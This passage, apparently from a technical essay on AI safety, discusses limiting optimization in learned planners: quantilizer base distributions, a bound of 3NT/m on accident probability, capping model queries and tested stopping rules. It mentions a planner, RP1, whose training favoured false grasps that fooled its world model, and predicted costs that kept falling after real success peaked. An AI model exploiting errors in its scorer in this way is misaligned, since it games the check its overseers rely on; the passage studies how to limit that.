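A designer who wants to rely on limited search must specify a base distribution. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem. The problem is easier for planners, because a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour can supply the base distribution, and the planner can draw several plans from it and select among them by score. The network must not have learned from the world model's scores. RP1's training had already favoured some false grasps, so even a strict limit on selection among its plans would start from a distribution produced by strong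 optimization.

Testing the base shows how much selection it can support. If $m$ independent simulated runs of the base contain no accident, the accident rate is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. A planner that picks the best of $N$ plans in each of $T$ decisions then has a total accident probability of at most

$$\frac{3NT}{m}.$$

For eight proposals, 1,000 decisions and a tolerated risk of 1%, the designer needs 2.4 million accident-free runs. For 9,000 proposals, the number is 2.7 billion. These figures assume that the simulator reproduces the accident and that the test situations match those in use. They cover only accidents that a single plan causes, because selection over many decisions can multiply the probability of a longer chain of events.

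The cap should limit model queries rather than time, because a faster model allows more queries per second. It also has to cover everything that moves the plan away from the base, including gradient updates, refitted proposals and starts from the previous solution. Each of these can undo a limit that looks strict for one batch of candidates.

For adaptive planners such as CEM, engineers can use a stopping rule instead of a strict bound if they set the rule by executing plans. They need to execute plans because, in Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, the predicted cost kept falling after real success had peaked. The best round to stop at differs between tasks and models, so engineers have to repeat the test whenever either changes. The test also detects only common failures. An accident that never happens in 148 test problems, the number used on Wall, could still happen in 2% of decisions.
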